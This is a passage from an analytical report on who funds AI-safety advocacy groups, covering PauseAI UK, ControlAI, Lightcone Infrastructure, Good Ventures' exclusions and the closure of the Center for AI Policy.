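That summer PauseAI UK reported that it had raised around £13,000 in two months and could last about three more months at its lowest level of spending. Donations at that rate would come to £78,000 a year, not far below its normal costs, but an emergency appeal usually brings in more at first than later. SFF gave PauseAI UK nothing in its 2026 round. Its award to the Dutch foundation could have helped indirectly, because the foundation's $1 million plan included support for existing national groups. The public record does not show whether PauseAI UK received any of that money or how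 it managed after the summer.

PauseAI UK's name gives it an unusual protection against pressure from donors because it commits the group to a pause. The group acknowledges that campaigners often have short-term reasons to weaken their demands, and it welcomes this commitment. A group with a vaguer name could quietly switch to safety standards if a funder preferred them, but PauseAI UK would have to explain the change or choose a new name.

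### ControlAI and its donors

ControlAI began in October 2023. It ran three campaigns in its first months, including one against deepfakes. Since the end of 2024 it has worked only on the risk that superintelligence will kill everyone, and it wants an international ban on developing superintelligence. Unlike PauseAI, it does not ask for a general halt to more capable AI, although its leaders accept that a ban would slow general-purpose AI considerably.

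It mainly meets legislators, explains the danger plainly and asks them to sign a public statement. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, reports more than 300 meetings and 120 supporters, around 110 of them in the UK, where about half of the lawmakers the group briefed signed. In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about six months, and parliamentary hearings followed.

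These are impressive results for a team of fewer than 15 people. But signatories of the British statement asked the government to introduce the binding regulation it had promised for the most powerful AI systems, not a ban, so the number of signatures overstates support for ControlAI's actual goal. ControlAI also tracks a better measure, which is how many lawmakers publicly mention extinction risk or preventing superintelligence after a briefing. In the UK, 21 did.

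The group helped with a proposed amendment to a British bill. The amendment would provide an off switch for data centers or AI systems in an emergency. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, eleven members of Parliament from three parties sponsored the amendment, which would also require a government report that considered superintelligence as a possible cause of such emergencies. The amendment is closer to MIRI's second choice than to a ban.

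ControlAI discloses little about who funds its work. It is a nonprofit company in the UK and a 501(c)(4) in the US, where it does not have to publish its donors' names. The clearest evidence comes from Germany, where the US organization registered as a lobbyist in January 2026 and had to name large donors. The Bundestag lobby register (2026) lists €110,001–120,000 in donations between February and December 2025. It names one large donor, Secure Future Research, whose gift falls in the same range as the total. The money was for general expenses.

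The register does not show who is behind Secure Future Research. The sum might have paid for one employee in Washington, but not the staff in London or much advertising, so most of ControlAI's money probably went to the British company. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not include ControlAI in its main rounds from 2024 through 2026, although its evaluators supported several other groups that want strict limits on AI.

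Outsiders cannot tell how many donors ControlAI has or whether losing one could force it to close, though they can calculate that risk for PauseAI. ControlAI's secrecy about its donors may protect those who do not want to be associated with a ban, but it also means no one can cite the group as evidence that campaigners can do without a dominant funder.

### The case for $50 million a year

In April 2026 ControlAI's leaders asked for far more money than any of these groups had raised. They estimated that $50 million a year would give them about a 10 percent chance of achieving an international ban within the next few years, and that $500 million a year would raise the chance to about 30 percent. They called the $50 million figure very rough and gave a range of $30–80 million. Their estimates imply that each additional $50 million a year beyond the first would add a little over two percentage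 points on average.

The plan would expand work that ControlAI already does:

| | Early 2026 | With $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who brief the US Congress | 1 or 2 | about 18 |
| Views of its messages in the US | about 200 million | about 2 billion |
| Supporters it can contact by email | 180,000 | 2 million |

Another six or so people would work with state legislators, and about six would manage the advertising. ControlAI would more than triple its British work and build similar operations in the other G7 countries and at the European Union's institutions. A further $5 million would pay for one or two people in each of many other countries, enough to cover almost all of the G20.

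Miotti and colleagues expect that 18 advocates could meet every member of Congress within three to six months. Each advocate would have to see about 30 of the 535 members, or five to ten a month. Over the previous five months, roughly one employee had met 18 members, fewer than four a month. Meeting congressional staff looks much easier, since the same employee had also briefed over 90 offices. ControlAI's leaders admit that the advocates may spend much of their time with staff.

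If ControlAI spent $16 million on advertisements at the average YouTube rate of about $9 per thousand views, it would get nearly 1.8 billion views, though the total could range from 700 million to 5.3 billion depending on the price. Its leaders assume that a person must see each message at least seven to ten times to remember it. Two billion views spread evenly would give each American adult between seven and eight, which is barely enough for one message, and ControlAI has several. It would therefore probably concentrate on a small part of the population, for instance by showing its advertisements about 30 times each to a tenth of adults.

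That might be enough to worry a candidate in a swing state, but it is far less than the society-wide awareness that, according to the same plan, a ban would require.

The plan for contacting politicians is less sensitive to error. About 2 percent of ControlAI's 180,000 supporters, or 3,600 people, currently act when it emails them. With two million supporters, the same rate would produce 40,000 messages. ControlAI's leaders expect the rate to fall somewhat as the list grows, but not to a tenth of its present level. At that rate, two million supporters would send about 4,000 messages, hardly more than now.

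ControlAI's leaders argue that $50 million could be enough, mainly because they expect much less opposition than recent American campaigns over abortion and marijuana faced. Those campaigns cost roughly $400 million and $185 million because each side had to outspend an opponent. The leaders expect less resistance to a ban because hardly anyone wants to die. But most people who oppose a ban share that wish to live, and oppose it because they doubt the danger, think a rival country would carry on, or expect to make a great deal of money. The leaders say they allowed for more lobbying by AI companies as superintelligence approaches.

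The weakest part of the proposal is its probabilities. According to a footnote, they come "mostly by gut feeling", although ControlAI originally put the 10 percent chance in the title. One reader objected that the text didn't explain why $500 million should bring a 30 percent chance of success instead of 3 percent or 0.3 percent. Another wanted a record of earlier forecasts, such as past reports showing that the group had accurately predicted its costs and results. A third defended the figures as an ordinary way for people in this community to express confidence, but ControlAI's leaders changed the title.

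They also said that two of them had guessed the numbers separately, and both came close to 10 and 30 percent. One had first listed the main obstacles and estimated the chance of overcoming each, but worried that a longer list would always produce a smaller answer. He settled on an intuitive figure, slightly lower than he would have given without the exercise. Because the two are colleagues who work on the same plan every day, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

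Their footnote lists six conditions. ControlAI has to keep a good internal culture while growing very fast, its cost estimates have to hold, and it has to keep raising money at this level. AI extinction has to become one of the ten most prominent issues in the US and in two or three other major countries. Governments have to act on the right understanding of the danger, and they have to reach a ban that the major powers accept or that a coalition can enforce on those that refuse. For there to be a 10 percent chance of meeting all six, each must have on average about a 68 percent chance once the earlier ones are met. If each had a 50 percent chance, the combined probability would be 1.6 percent.

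A 68 percent chance seems plausible for the conditions about ControlAI itself but high for the political ones, which no campaign on AI has come close to meeting. A donor who thinks the real chance is only 1 percent might still consider $50 million well spent, given what is at stake. Such a donor would care more about whether the campaign could make things worse. One critic pointed out that some of the people who took AI risk most seriously had responded by founding OpenAI and Anthropic, and the critic feared that alarmed governments would likewise start an arms race. ControlAI's leaders answered that decisions are more widely shared in democracies than in companies, and that they knew of no route to a lasting ban without broad awareness of the danger.

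Few donors could pay for ControlAI's plan. It would cost about four-fifths of the $63.6 million in SFF's 2026 main round, but only about 5 percent of what Coefficient Giving expected to direct to AI safety that year. ControlAI asked to hear from institutions and individuals who could give at least $100,000, and it had no way to accept smaller gifts. A campaign this large has to persuade at least one very rich person or foundation, while a protest group can survive on donations from many small donors.

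### What Open Philanthropy told them, and Moskovitz's later grant

Of the four groups' leaders, only Elmore is known to have described an answer from Open Philanthropy. In her appeal, she wrote that in 2023 it gave her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause as a policy or an advocacy goal. She now believes that those reasons were a pretext and that Open Philanthropy was serving Anthropic's interests.

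Elmore's account shows that she raised the idea and that Open Philanthropy turned it down, though not necessarily that she applied for a grant. She does not give its reasons. Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic might explain the refusal, but Karnofsky publicly favored having someone campaign for a pause that same year. Another possibility is that Elmore was still working on her own, with no organization to fund. Lobbying is also awkward for a private foundation. One of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers later wrote that it declined the vast majority of proposals, for many different reasons, and that people could not infer the reason from a refusal alone.

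Elmore also wrote that many effective altruists took their cues from Open Philanthropy. If so, its refusal would also have lost her support from others. Her group's high rank in the Forum's vote, the $90,000 donation and the grants from FLI are evidence against this, since the voters included many of the people she had in mind. The effect may have been stronger among professional grantmakers and potential employees than among the Forum's voters.

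No known public account shows whether PauseAI, PauseAI UK or ControlAI ever applied to Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving. PauseAI UK could rely on the Dutch foundation until 2026, so it had little reason to apply. Tax rules on foundation grants to a 501(c)(4) would have made it difficult for Good Ventures to fund ControlAI's US organization. All three groups may also have decided not to apply because they expected a refusal, which would be a form of funder pressure that leaves no record.

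Moskovitz funded the $480,000 grant to PauseAI in 2026 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), not through Coefficient. SFF's evaluators propose the grants, so the award is weak evidence that he personally favors a pause. However, he did not contribute to every grant in the round. SFF lists Tallinn alone as the source for dozens of them, including the one to PauseAI's German group.

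## 2024–2025: Good Ventures narrows its giving and Lightcone turns to other donors

Unlike the pause campaigns, Lightcone Infrastructure had received millions of dollars on Open Philanthropy's advice. It lost this support when the donors became less willing to be associated with its kind of work.

### What Good Ventures announced

In mid-2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a few areas that together made up less than 5 percent of its yearly giving. It still planned to increase its giving through Open Philanthropy in the fields it already supported, but by default it would not enter new ones in the near term. It wanted to support fewer strategies, limited to those its leaders believed in and had the time and energy to follow.

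Good Ventures was giving roughly $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. The areas it left could have been receiving up to five percent of that, or $30 million, which is more than SFF distributed in all of 2024, though several of those areas had nothing to do with AI.

The announcement did not list the areas Good Ventures was leaving. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave only one example, research on whether AI systems might have interests that count morally, which his staff had wanted to explore and Good Ventures did not want to fund. Readers worked out much of the rest from what grantees told them. Good Ventures was also leaving the welfare of wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, some work on gene editing, and efforts to build the rationality community, a loose movement centered on LessWrong whose members try to reason more accurately and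 began worrying about AI early. The budget for farm animals stayed the same, so the money in that field moved to other projects.

Open Philanthropy had already told the affected grantees, and Berger apologized to them for the unpleasant surprise. He warned that his staff would now hesitate to recommend anything likely to take up much of the donors' time. He also called the field's reliance on one funder a structural risk, particularly in work on global catastrophes, and said Open Philanthropy would do more to advise other donors. An anonymous commenter had heard that staff were told to drop the areas rather than seek other funding for them. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy remained open to such work if another donor wanted to support it.

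### Why Moskovitz wanted fewer areas

Moskovitz answered many of the comments on the announcement. Readers mostly concluded that he was protecting his reputation. He thought this explanation was far too narrow and asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing him.

Moskovitz's main argument was that every area drew on his energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence, all of which were scarcer than money. For example, he was anxious about retribution for his work in national politics, but he believed in it enough to put up with the anxiety. Insect welfare cost little money, but he had thought about it for a long time without becoming convinced that it was a better use of his attention than chickens, cows or pigs. He preferred to leave it to a donor who felt strongly about it.

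Moskovitz also felt responsible for whatever his grants led to. "But I do want agency over our grants," he wrote, adding that he was tired of discovering he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. Many people in San Francisco resented him as a supporter of Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because of a 2019 grant he had made for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, and a public statement explaining this and the grant helped only slightly.

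Some readers suggested that he endow an independent fund for unusual projects. He had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would blame him for the fund's choices too.

Moskovitz disagreed with the rationality community about "decoupling", the habit of judging a person's ideas on one subject without regard to their opinions on others. He thought this made room for people with fringe views, even at events that rationalists did not run. He wrote that he could not set other people's norms, "but I can control whether I fuel it." Habryka answered that hearing people out was different from welcoming them, and that the community was very selective about whom it respected in the long run.

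Moskovitz had first tried to exclude problems one at a time, but he could not tell from a proposal which grants he would later regret. He did not have time to get to know every grantee, and he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to let its staff decide. So he chose broad exclusions and accepted that they would rule out some valuable work. A grantee could therefore lose Good Ventures' support even if Open Philanthropy's staff still thought highly of it.

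He kept the details private partly because he expected effective altruists to fight over every one of them. This spared him some arguments, but organizations had to guess where the limits were, and cautious organizations may avoid more than they need to when the limits are unclear.

Moskovitz and Habryka both wanted the field to have more large donors, but they disagreed about how to attract them. Moskovitz thought the movement had become less appealing to other funders as he supported more unusual work. Habryka thought such work had drawn in Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb. Buterin and McCaleb's gifts to Lightcone show that some wealthy people will fund it, but it is hard to know how many donors it kept away.

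### What Lightcone lost

Besides LessWrong, Lightcone runs the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research, and Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley. Other organizations hold conferences and training programs there. Lightcone bought the property, a hotel, for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. Lightcone's small team also helped build the software for SFF's allocation process.

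Open Philanthropy recommended an early grant of $300,000 to LessWrong. Grants of $4.5 million over two years followed in September 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*, and another $2.96 million, also over two years, in October 2023. These awards total $7.76 million.

The 2023 grants to Lightcone already included a partial withdrawal. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* lists $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support (2023)* gives an award date well before the public announcement in 2024.

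Habryka recalled applying to Open Philanthropy around the spring of 2023. After six months of delays, he said, it told him it would fund only LessWrong, without having asked what his other projects would cost. Those projects included Lightspeed Grants, which he had built partly so that donors besides Tallinn could give through it. He wanted Open Philanthropy to pay for its development and running costs, not for the grants themselves.

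Habryka conceded that Open Philanthropy could reasonably have thought Tallinn better placed to pay, but said its staff had discouraged him over several years from working on SFF and Lightspeed. If he is right, Open Philanthropy discouraged one of the few serious attempts to make the field less dependent on Good Ventures, the dominant funder it advised. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear this and that he, too, disliked being the only large donor.

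In 2024 Good Ventures also ruled out funding LessWrong. Eli Rose, a grantmaker who had worked on several of Lightcone's grants, later said that Open Philanthropy therefore never decided whether it would otherwise have renewed its support. Rose thought LessWrong had done a lot of good. Open Philanthropy had surveyed about 200 people doing promising work on catastrophic risks in 2020 and about 350 in 2023, and many said the site had influenced their careers. But he suspected that extra money would achieve much less than earlier money had, since users write most of the site's content. Open Philanthropy's staff valued LessWrong, as Habryka claimed, but they might still have cut its grant.

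Besides Open Philanthropy, Lightcone had lost the charitable arm of FTX, one of its three main funders, when the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. In his fundraising appeal *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), Habryka reported that Lightcone returned about half of FTX's money and spent another 15 percent of it on legal fees.

Tallinn and a related organization provided $1.7 million for Lightcone's settlement with FTX's estate, partly as an advance on future gifts. Tallinn expects to pay Lightcone only half of what SFF's evaluators recommend until he has recovered $1.29 million. About half of the evaluators have also typically had to abstain from judging Lightcone because of friendships, which further reduces its SFF awards.

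Habryka estimated very roughly that Lightcone could now count on only a sixth of its 2022 funding. FTX and Open Philanthropy had each provided about a third, and Tallinn was holding back another sixth. By those figures, Open Philanthropy's departure accounts for about two-fifths of the loss. Lightcone's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million.

### Two public appeals

Large gifts from individuals kept Lightcone running through 2023. Buterin and McCaleb gave $1 million each, the writer Scott Alexander gave $100,000, and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. By late 2024 Lightcone had only about $200,000 in the bank, and Habryka asked the public for $3 million. The target was unusually high because Lightcone had put off a $1 million interest payment on Lighthaven's mortgage.

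The appeal raised just over $2 million. In mid-2025, grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, a smaller grantmaker, let Lightcone make the delayed payment without borrowing against a building it owns next door. Habryka doubted the Infrastructure Fund would give again, because he expected its new leaders to worry more about their reputation.

Some donors were in effect paying for a service they used. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave $3,000 and said that if all LessWrong users followed a similar policy, the site would have reasonable funding. He suspected that beyond about $3 million, other organizations could do more with the money. A group without a popular website would have trouble raising money this way.

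Customers paid for about half of what Lightcone spent in 2025. Lighthaven earned $3.2 million and cost $3.6 million, including a year's interest. Donations covered the $400,000 gap, $1.7 million for LessWrong and other projects, and the delayed $1 million payment.

Lighthaven's largest known customer was MATS, a training program supported by Open Philanthropy, which accounted for about $1.2 million of the venue's revenue in 2025. Some of that probably came from Open Philanthropy's grants to MATS, which would mean that Open Philanthropy's money was still reaching Lightcone as rent. MATS then decided to move to a building of its own.

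In late 2025 Habryka asked for $2 million to continue as before and hoped for $3 million. If Lightcone raised less than $1.4 million, he expected to close it and sell Lighthaven. SFF promised 12.5 cents for each dollar donated, up to $325,000. The rate would have been 25 cents if Tallinn had not been holding back half.

By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page showed that it had raised $1,457,155, just above the minimum. The total was probably higher, since large donors could also give directly. Lightcone had to find new donors every winter, and it had less than a month's money when that appeal began. MIRI still expected to end the year with $10 million, enough to give it years to look for new donors.

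### Habryka's account of how the exclusions worked

In a LessWrong comment in the fall of 2024, Habryka made the broader accusation that concern for Moskovitz's reputation now largely determined whom Open Philanthropy would support. He warned that he was speculating about people's efforts to manage appearances and was more likely than usual to be wrong, though he was quite confident of the general trend.

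Habryka's best-supported claim was that the exclusions applied to whole organizations. He said that a group that did useful AI safety research and also ran a summer camp on rationality could lose all its funding, not just the money for the camp, unless the camp was a very small part of its work. He wrote that several Open Philanthropy employees had confirmed this, and he gave Lightcone, two summer programs and community groups in the Czech Republic as examples. Moskovitz had also acknowledged, in his comments on the announcement, that he needed "broad strokes".

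Habryka thought grantees also had to meet a requirement that nobody would state, which was to avoid saying strange or controversial things, annoying Open Philanthropy's potential allies or straining Moskovitz's relationships. He thought grantees who didn't comply would get less and less money, and eventually none. He believed Open Philanthropy kept quiet about the requirement because admitting to it would itself look bad. His claim is very hard to check, because when a funder shrinks a grant without explanation, others can't tell whether it disliked the group's public statements or its results.

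Habryka guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that Redwood Research could no longer get a grant, but it received a very large one about a year later. He also listed Joe Carlsmith among the people who had shaped the field and could not get funding, although Carlsmith was then working at Open Philanthropy. Habryka explained that he meant funding for whatever these people considered most important, which makes the claim nearly impossible for outsiders to test.

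He also speculated, without giving a source, that FAR.AI's leaders were unhappy because Open Philanthropy kept pushing them to recruit and train people instead of doing research they considered important. He doubted that they could get more money for projects like their shared office in Berkeley.

In January 2026, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced FAR.AI's funding commitments for 2025 and listed Coefficient Giving first among the main supporters. FAR.AI planned to double its research team from 15 people to more than 30 and expand its workshops and fellowships. This makes it unlikely that Coefficient wanted FAR.AI to give up research, at least by then. But the announcement does not specify what each funder paid for, and an organization would be unlikely to mention a disagreement with a funder while thanking its donors.

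One commenter gave a simpler explanation for part of Habryka's list, saying that Open Philanthropy funded few technical groups of any kind because it had only two grantmakers for technical AI safety. An alignment researcher at an AI company thought that more political influence might be worth losing some safety grants, because election outcomes could matter more. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy's political work had done harm, and that hiding such a trade misled everyone who had to plan around it.

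### Testimony about self-censorship

Another commenter was more comfortable than Habryka with organizations that "play politics", but reported seeing Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers. The commenter believed Open Philanthropy considered the people involved too inexperienced and the possible damage too great.

The commenter accepted that this was a real dilemma, because few people understood both advanced AI and government. But the commenter thought Open Philanthropy had repeatedly failed to support people willing to talk openly about losing control of AI. The active blocking had become less common, and some of it might have prevented harm.

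The same commenter said that people close to Open Philanthropy habitually checked with others before saying or doing anything. Someone with a new plan might have to defend it in a document of ten pages or more, and would face much more criticism for acting than for doing nothing. Such habits could keep people quiet without any instruction from a funder, so this account of self-censorship is more believable than one that depends on hints about a secret test. However, the commenter did not identify any of the blocked projects, so others cannot judge whether Open Philanthropy's objections were sound.

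Both critics were describing other people's behavior. Nobody in these exchanges admitted to withholding an opinion to protect a grant, although anyone who had would have good reason not to say so. The critics who spoke most freely, such as Habryka, had already lost their funding. Moskovitz trusted Habryka's reading of how people felt. He wrote that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions" and promised to try to reduce it. He did not work in Open Philanthropy's office, so his remark adds little independent evidence.

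### Muehlhauser's reply

In November 2024, Luke Muehlhauser responded to what he called a growing number of misconceptions by writing in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024) that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental questions, including whether AI posed a catastrophic risk. He also wrote that its grantees often supported conflicting policies, and that some advocated rules that practically every leading AI company seemed to oppose.

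Several grantees regularly criticized AI companies in their official communications, but Muehlhauser thought such criticism was still too rare. He considered the companies' safety precautions inadequate and wanted people to celebrate and protect whistleblowers.

This is good evidence that grantees did not have to protect AI companies. It answers Habryka less well, because he was mainly worried about Moskovitz's reputation. Habryka had already written that Open Philanthropy no longer minded criticism of OpenAI, and that criticizing Anthropic was only slightly risky. In his response to Muehlhauser, he agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its own critics. He thought a group was much more likely to lose its grant for publicly criticizing Moskovitz or Good Ventures.

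Muehlhauser also pointed out that his colleagues regularly advised more than 20 donors besides Good Ventures on catastrophic risks. In the past year they had helped move tens of millions of dollars from these donors, some of it to organizations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. The donors rejected most recommendations, but a group recommended to several of them often got funding eventually. Some groups were better off without Good Ventures, such as policy organizations outside the United States that needed local backing, or groups that wanted a funder with no connections to AI companies.

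A refusal from Good Ventures was therefore not always final. But Habryka's appeals do not mention any donor that Open Philanthropy found for Lightcone.

Muehlhauser wrote that work with conservative audiences was especially urgent because most people in AI policy leaned left. His team regularly recommended such projects to several funders, but a reader noticed that he had not named Good Ventures among them. Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might change, but that they excluded far less than Habryka had claimed when he said they ruled out everything "even slightly right of center". Good Ventures still funded a lot of work that involved Republicans, including the Horizon fellowship, which places people in congressional offices of both parties.

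Muehlhauser thought the restriction should make little difference to anyone's plans. Other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for right-of-center groups, but after years of searching his team had found only a few good enough proposals. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could do this work, partly because of its own earlier choices. He knew of one or two projects that had found money, and he thought Open Philanthropy had slightly hindered them. Muehlhauser guessed that in those cases his team had considered the proposals weak.

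They could both be right, because conservatives who expect a refusal may never write a proposal, and grantmakers will then see few proposals from conservatives. Readers pointed to earlier grants for immigration policy at the Niskanen Center, which grew out of the libertarian movement, and for criminal justice reform at the American Conservative Union. These grants show that Open Philanthropy had been willing to work with the right, but none were for AI policy.

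### How much of the money came from Good Ventures

Habryka estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. If he was right, Open Philanthropy's other donors were too small to replace much of what Good Ventures withdrew. Muehlhauser said the estimate was wrong, including for his own team, which worked on AI governance and policy.

Habryka offered to bet that Good Ventures' share for 2024 was above 90 percent across all causes, not counting gifts that other donors would have made anyway. He conceded it might be substantially lower in AI policy. Muehlhauser declined to continue the argument but cited a pooled fund as a counterexample. Habryka thought other donors were putting about $20 million a year into that fund, and that Open Philanthropy deserved credit for about half of that money. At that rate, roughly three such funds would be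 needed to bring Good Ventures' share down to 95 percent.

Judging by Coefficient's later reports, Habryka's estimate of 95 percent for Good Ventures' share was probably too high, though he might still have won the bet. Coefficient directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024. If Good Ventures gave about $600 million, its share was at most about 86 percent, or about 92 percent if only half of the other donors' money is counted, as Habryka did for the pooled fund. In 2025 the other donors' total passed $200 million, and Good Ventures' share fell to around 80 percent. These figures cover all causes, so the share for AI may have been different.

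### The partial reversal in October 2025

On October 1, 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures was now open to supporting research on the moral status of AI systems. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future. Berger did not think this was a huge change, because Open Philanthropy was already finding other donors for such projects.

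The announcement did not mention building the rationality community. In Lightcone's appeal that winter, Habryka wrote that Coefficient still appeared to have some kind of blacklist that prevented it from recommending grants to his organization.

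## 2025: The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy had ten employees in Washington and lobbied Congress to regulate the most advanced AI systems. Open Philanthropy had never funded it, and it ran out of money in the spring of 2025, about two years after it started. Lightcone, by contrast, had found enough new donors to continue after Good Ventures withdrew.

### The law it wanted

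Four volunteers who had never worked in politics launched the center in June 2023. They wanted a federal agency that could license the most advanced AI systems, monitor the hardware behind them, and shut down development in an emergency. That September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published a one-page framework with similar ideas. The center's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* urged lawmakers to adopt several of the framework's ideas, including licenses for general-purpose models like GPT-4.

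The senators never turned their framework into a bill, so the center wrote one itself. It published the Responsible AI Act in April 2024 and a version meant to win more Republican support a year later. In his May 2025 appeal, the center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that the second version would require developers to hire private auditors to examine their most advanced models. A small government office would check the audits and could block a model's release if it found them inadequate.

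The bill would also require the largest data centers to verify their customers' identities. Wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter would have to report the sales. Victims of an AI disaster could sue as a group if they had suffered at least $1 billion in damage.

The center did not ask for a pause. Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better if governments could enact and enforce one, but congressional staff responded to the idea with "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". He expected his bill to give the government the data and technical experts it would need to enforce a pause later.

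Much of this resembles the policies that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had tentatively favored in 2023. The center therefore had no obvious disagreement with its field's largest funder about what the law should say, but they differed over whether the center should be lobbying for it.

### Two years of lobbying

The center held 406 meetings with congressional offices in just under two years, or about 50 a quarter. Green-Lowe wrote that the center met with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. Either he was counting a small group, or the pace rose considerably after the center hired experienced lobbyists.

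The center also held eight briefings on subjects such as AI in education and cybersecurity, reaching more than 150 congressional staff members. In February 2025 it brought teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill to demonstrate dangerous uses of AI, and Representative Bill Foster came for half an hour.

These figures measure effort. The best evidence of influence is that three congressional offices accepted the center's edits to their draft bills, though none of the three bills passed. The edits were the kind that would strengthen a safety office or keep its officials financially independent. Green-Lowe did not name the offices because doing so would break the unwritten rules of lobbying, so outsiders cannot judge how much the changes mattered.

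The center publicly endorsed about a dozen other bills, and three of the sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only organization listed as an endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA. Without such checks, terrorists might order the DNA with an AI's help.

A former employee who wrote a long post-mortem later in 2025 conceded that nobody really knows what impact the center had. Its staff were mostly building relationships that would become useful if a disaster or a popular movement made Congress want to act, which did not happen before the center closed. Congress produced two nonbinding reports on AI during these years, but according to Green-Lowe, they mentioned existential risk and alignment only in two footnotes, which dismissed the danger for lack of rigorous evidence.

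### From six-figure checks to an empty account

The center's first money came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list of Lightspeed grants has no entry under the center's name, so the amount Lightspeed gave is unclear. The center hired its first professionals that winter, and much of the volunteer team left soon afterward. Green-Lowe, whom the center had hired as legislative director, took over as executive director. He recruited the staff and, until October 2024, wrote all the grant applications.

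Fundraising was easy at first. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection in March 2024, but several other donors gave at least $100,000 each after a single half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that it took him about 80 hours to find and hire an employee and one hour to raise the money to pay that person for a year. He hired suitable people as quickly as he could find them.

In the second half of 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $288,000 for the center. The Main Track accounted for $185,000 of this, the Freedom Track for $64,000, and the simulated average evaluator for the rest. In the same round, SFF recommended $1,621,000, more than five times as much, for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another 501(c)(4) that lobbies on AI. SFF's evaluators were clearly willing to fund lobbying.

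The center reached its full size of ten people in January 2025. At that size it needed about $133,000 a month, or $1.6 million a year, and more than 90 percent of that went to salaries and health insurance. SFF's grant would have paid for a little over two months of expenses.

That year the center asked for money from Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, the writer Scott Alexander and the donor JueYan Zhang. All turned it down. Its income fell by more than half, and by May it had about $150,000 left, enough for five weeks. Judging by that balance, it must have started the year with about $700,000 at most, slightly more than five months' spending, just as it finished hiring.

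Green-Lowe's public appeal gave the center 30 days to find new funding. He listed five possible sources and a problem with each:

| Possible source | Problem |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Very competitive, and no decision until June |
| SFF | Planned to limit grants to 501(c)(4)s, and would not pay until September or October |
| Siegel Foundation | Had not yet agreed to accept an application |
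| A private donor | Had pledged money to a planned 501(c)(3) partner, which was waiting for the tax authorities |
| Donations through Manifund | Only for a project on chemical and biological risks, in competition with dozens of others |

Even if all five had given nearly as much as he could reasonably hope for, the center would have ended the year with no reserves. It also accepted gifts of up to $10,000 through its website, but it would have needed 160 of that size a year.

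Some employees started looking for other jobs, with Green-Lowe's encouragement. The staff kept publishing, and the Center for AI Policy released a report on AI agents on May 22. In June, Green-Lowe announced that he could no longer pay anyone and that the center had ceased operations. He kept the corporation and its website in existence and offered to return full-time if funding became available. The former employee assembled the center's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor.

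### What the funders told the center

Both detailed accounts of the closure come from former staff who wanted donors to spend more on advocacy. No funder is known to have published its own account. However, Green-Lowe released several of the replies he received, and Open Philanthropy explained its reasons at some length in its final email.

Open Philanthropy wrote that it thought highly of the center's policy ideas and that the center's lobbying record was better than it had first believed, but it still doubted the staff's political skills. It said 501(c)(4)s had to meet an especially high standard because lobbying is sensitive and gifts for it are not tax-deductible, which leaves few donors willing to fund it. It thought several other advocacy groups were by then doing great work, and there was not enough money for all of them. It suggested that the center was better at work an ordinary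 charity could do, such as developing policy and educating officials.

Longview told the center that it was doing good work but that Longview's donors had more promising options in AI policy. Longview was willing to reconsider, though probably not before the end of the year. Macroscopic gave no reason. One SFF evaluator admitted to knowing little about Washington and relying mainly on what people there had said. According to Green-Lowe, other funders had also heard from third parties that the center was not a good use of money.

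If several funders consulted the same few people, the eight refusals of 2025 were not eight independent judgments. The center may have lost its reputation through a handful of conversations it never learned about, though what was said in them could still have been accurate. One grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund knew the center firsthand, having worked there until February 2024. He told Green-Lowe that political advocacy seemed unpromising to him and that the center was not getting the results he wanted. He repeatedly offered to write out his objections but never did.

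Another manager at the same fund worried that the center would stop speaking plainly about extinction to gain influence. In reply, Green-Lowe cited three recent articles in which it had spoken plainly. The manager's objection is almost the opposite of Open Philanthropy's, and a lobbying group would have trouble satisfying both funders.

A reader of the appeal suspected that funders with investments in AI companies avoided groups that might slow those companies down, but was not confident that this had affected the center. The funding decisions do not fit this theory well, since Tallinn funded the SFF grant despite his investment in Anthropic, while MIRI declined to help.

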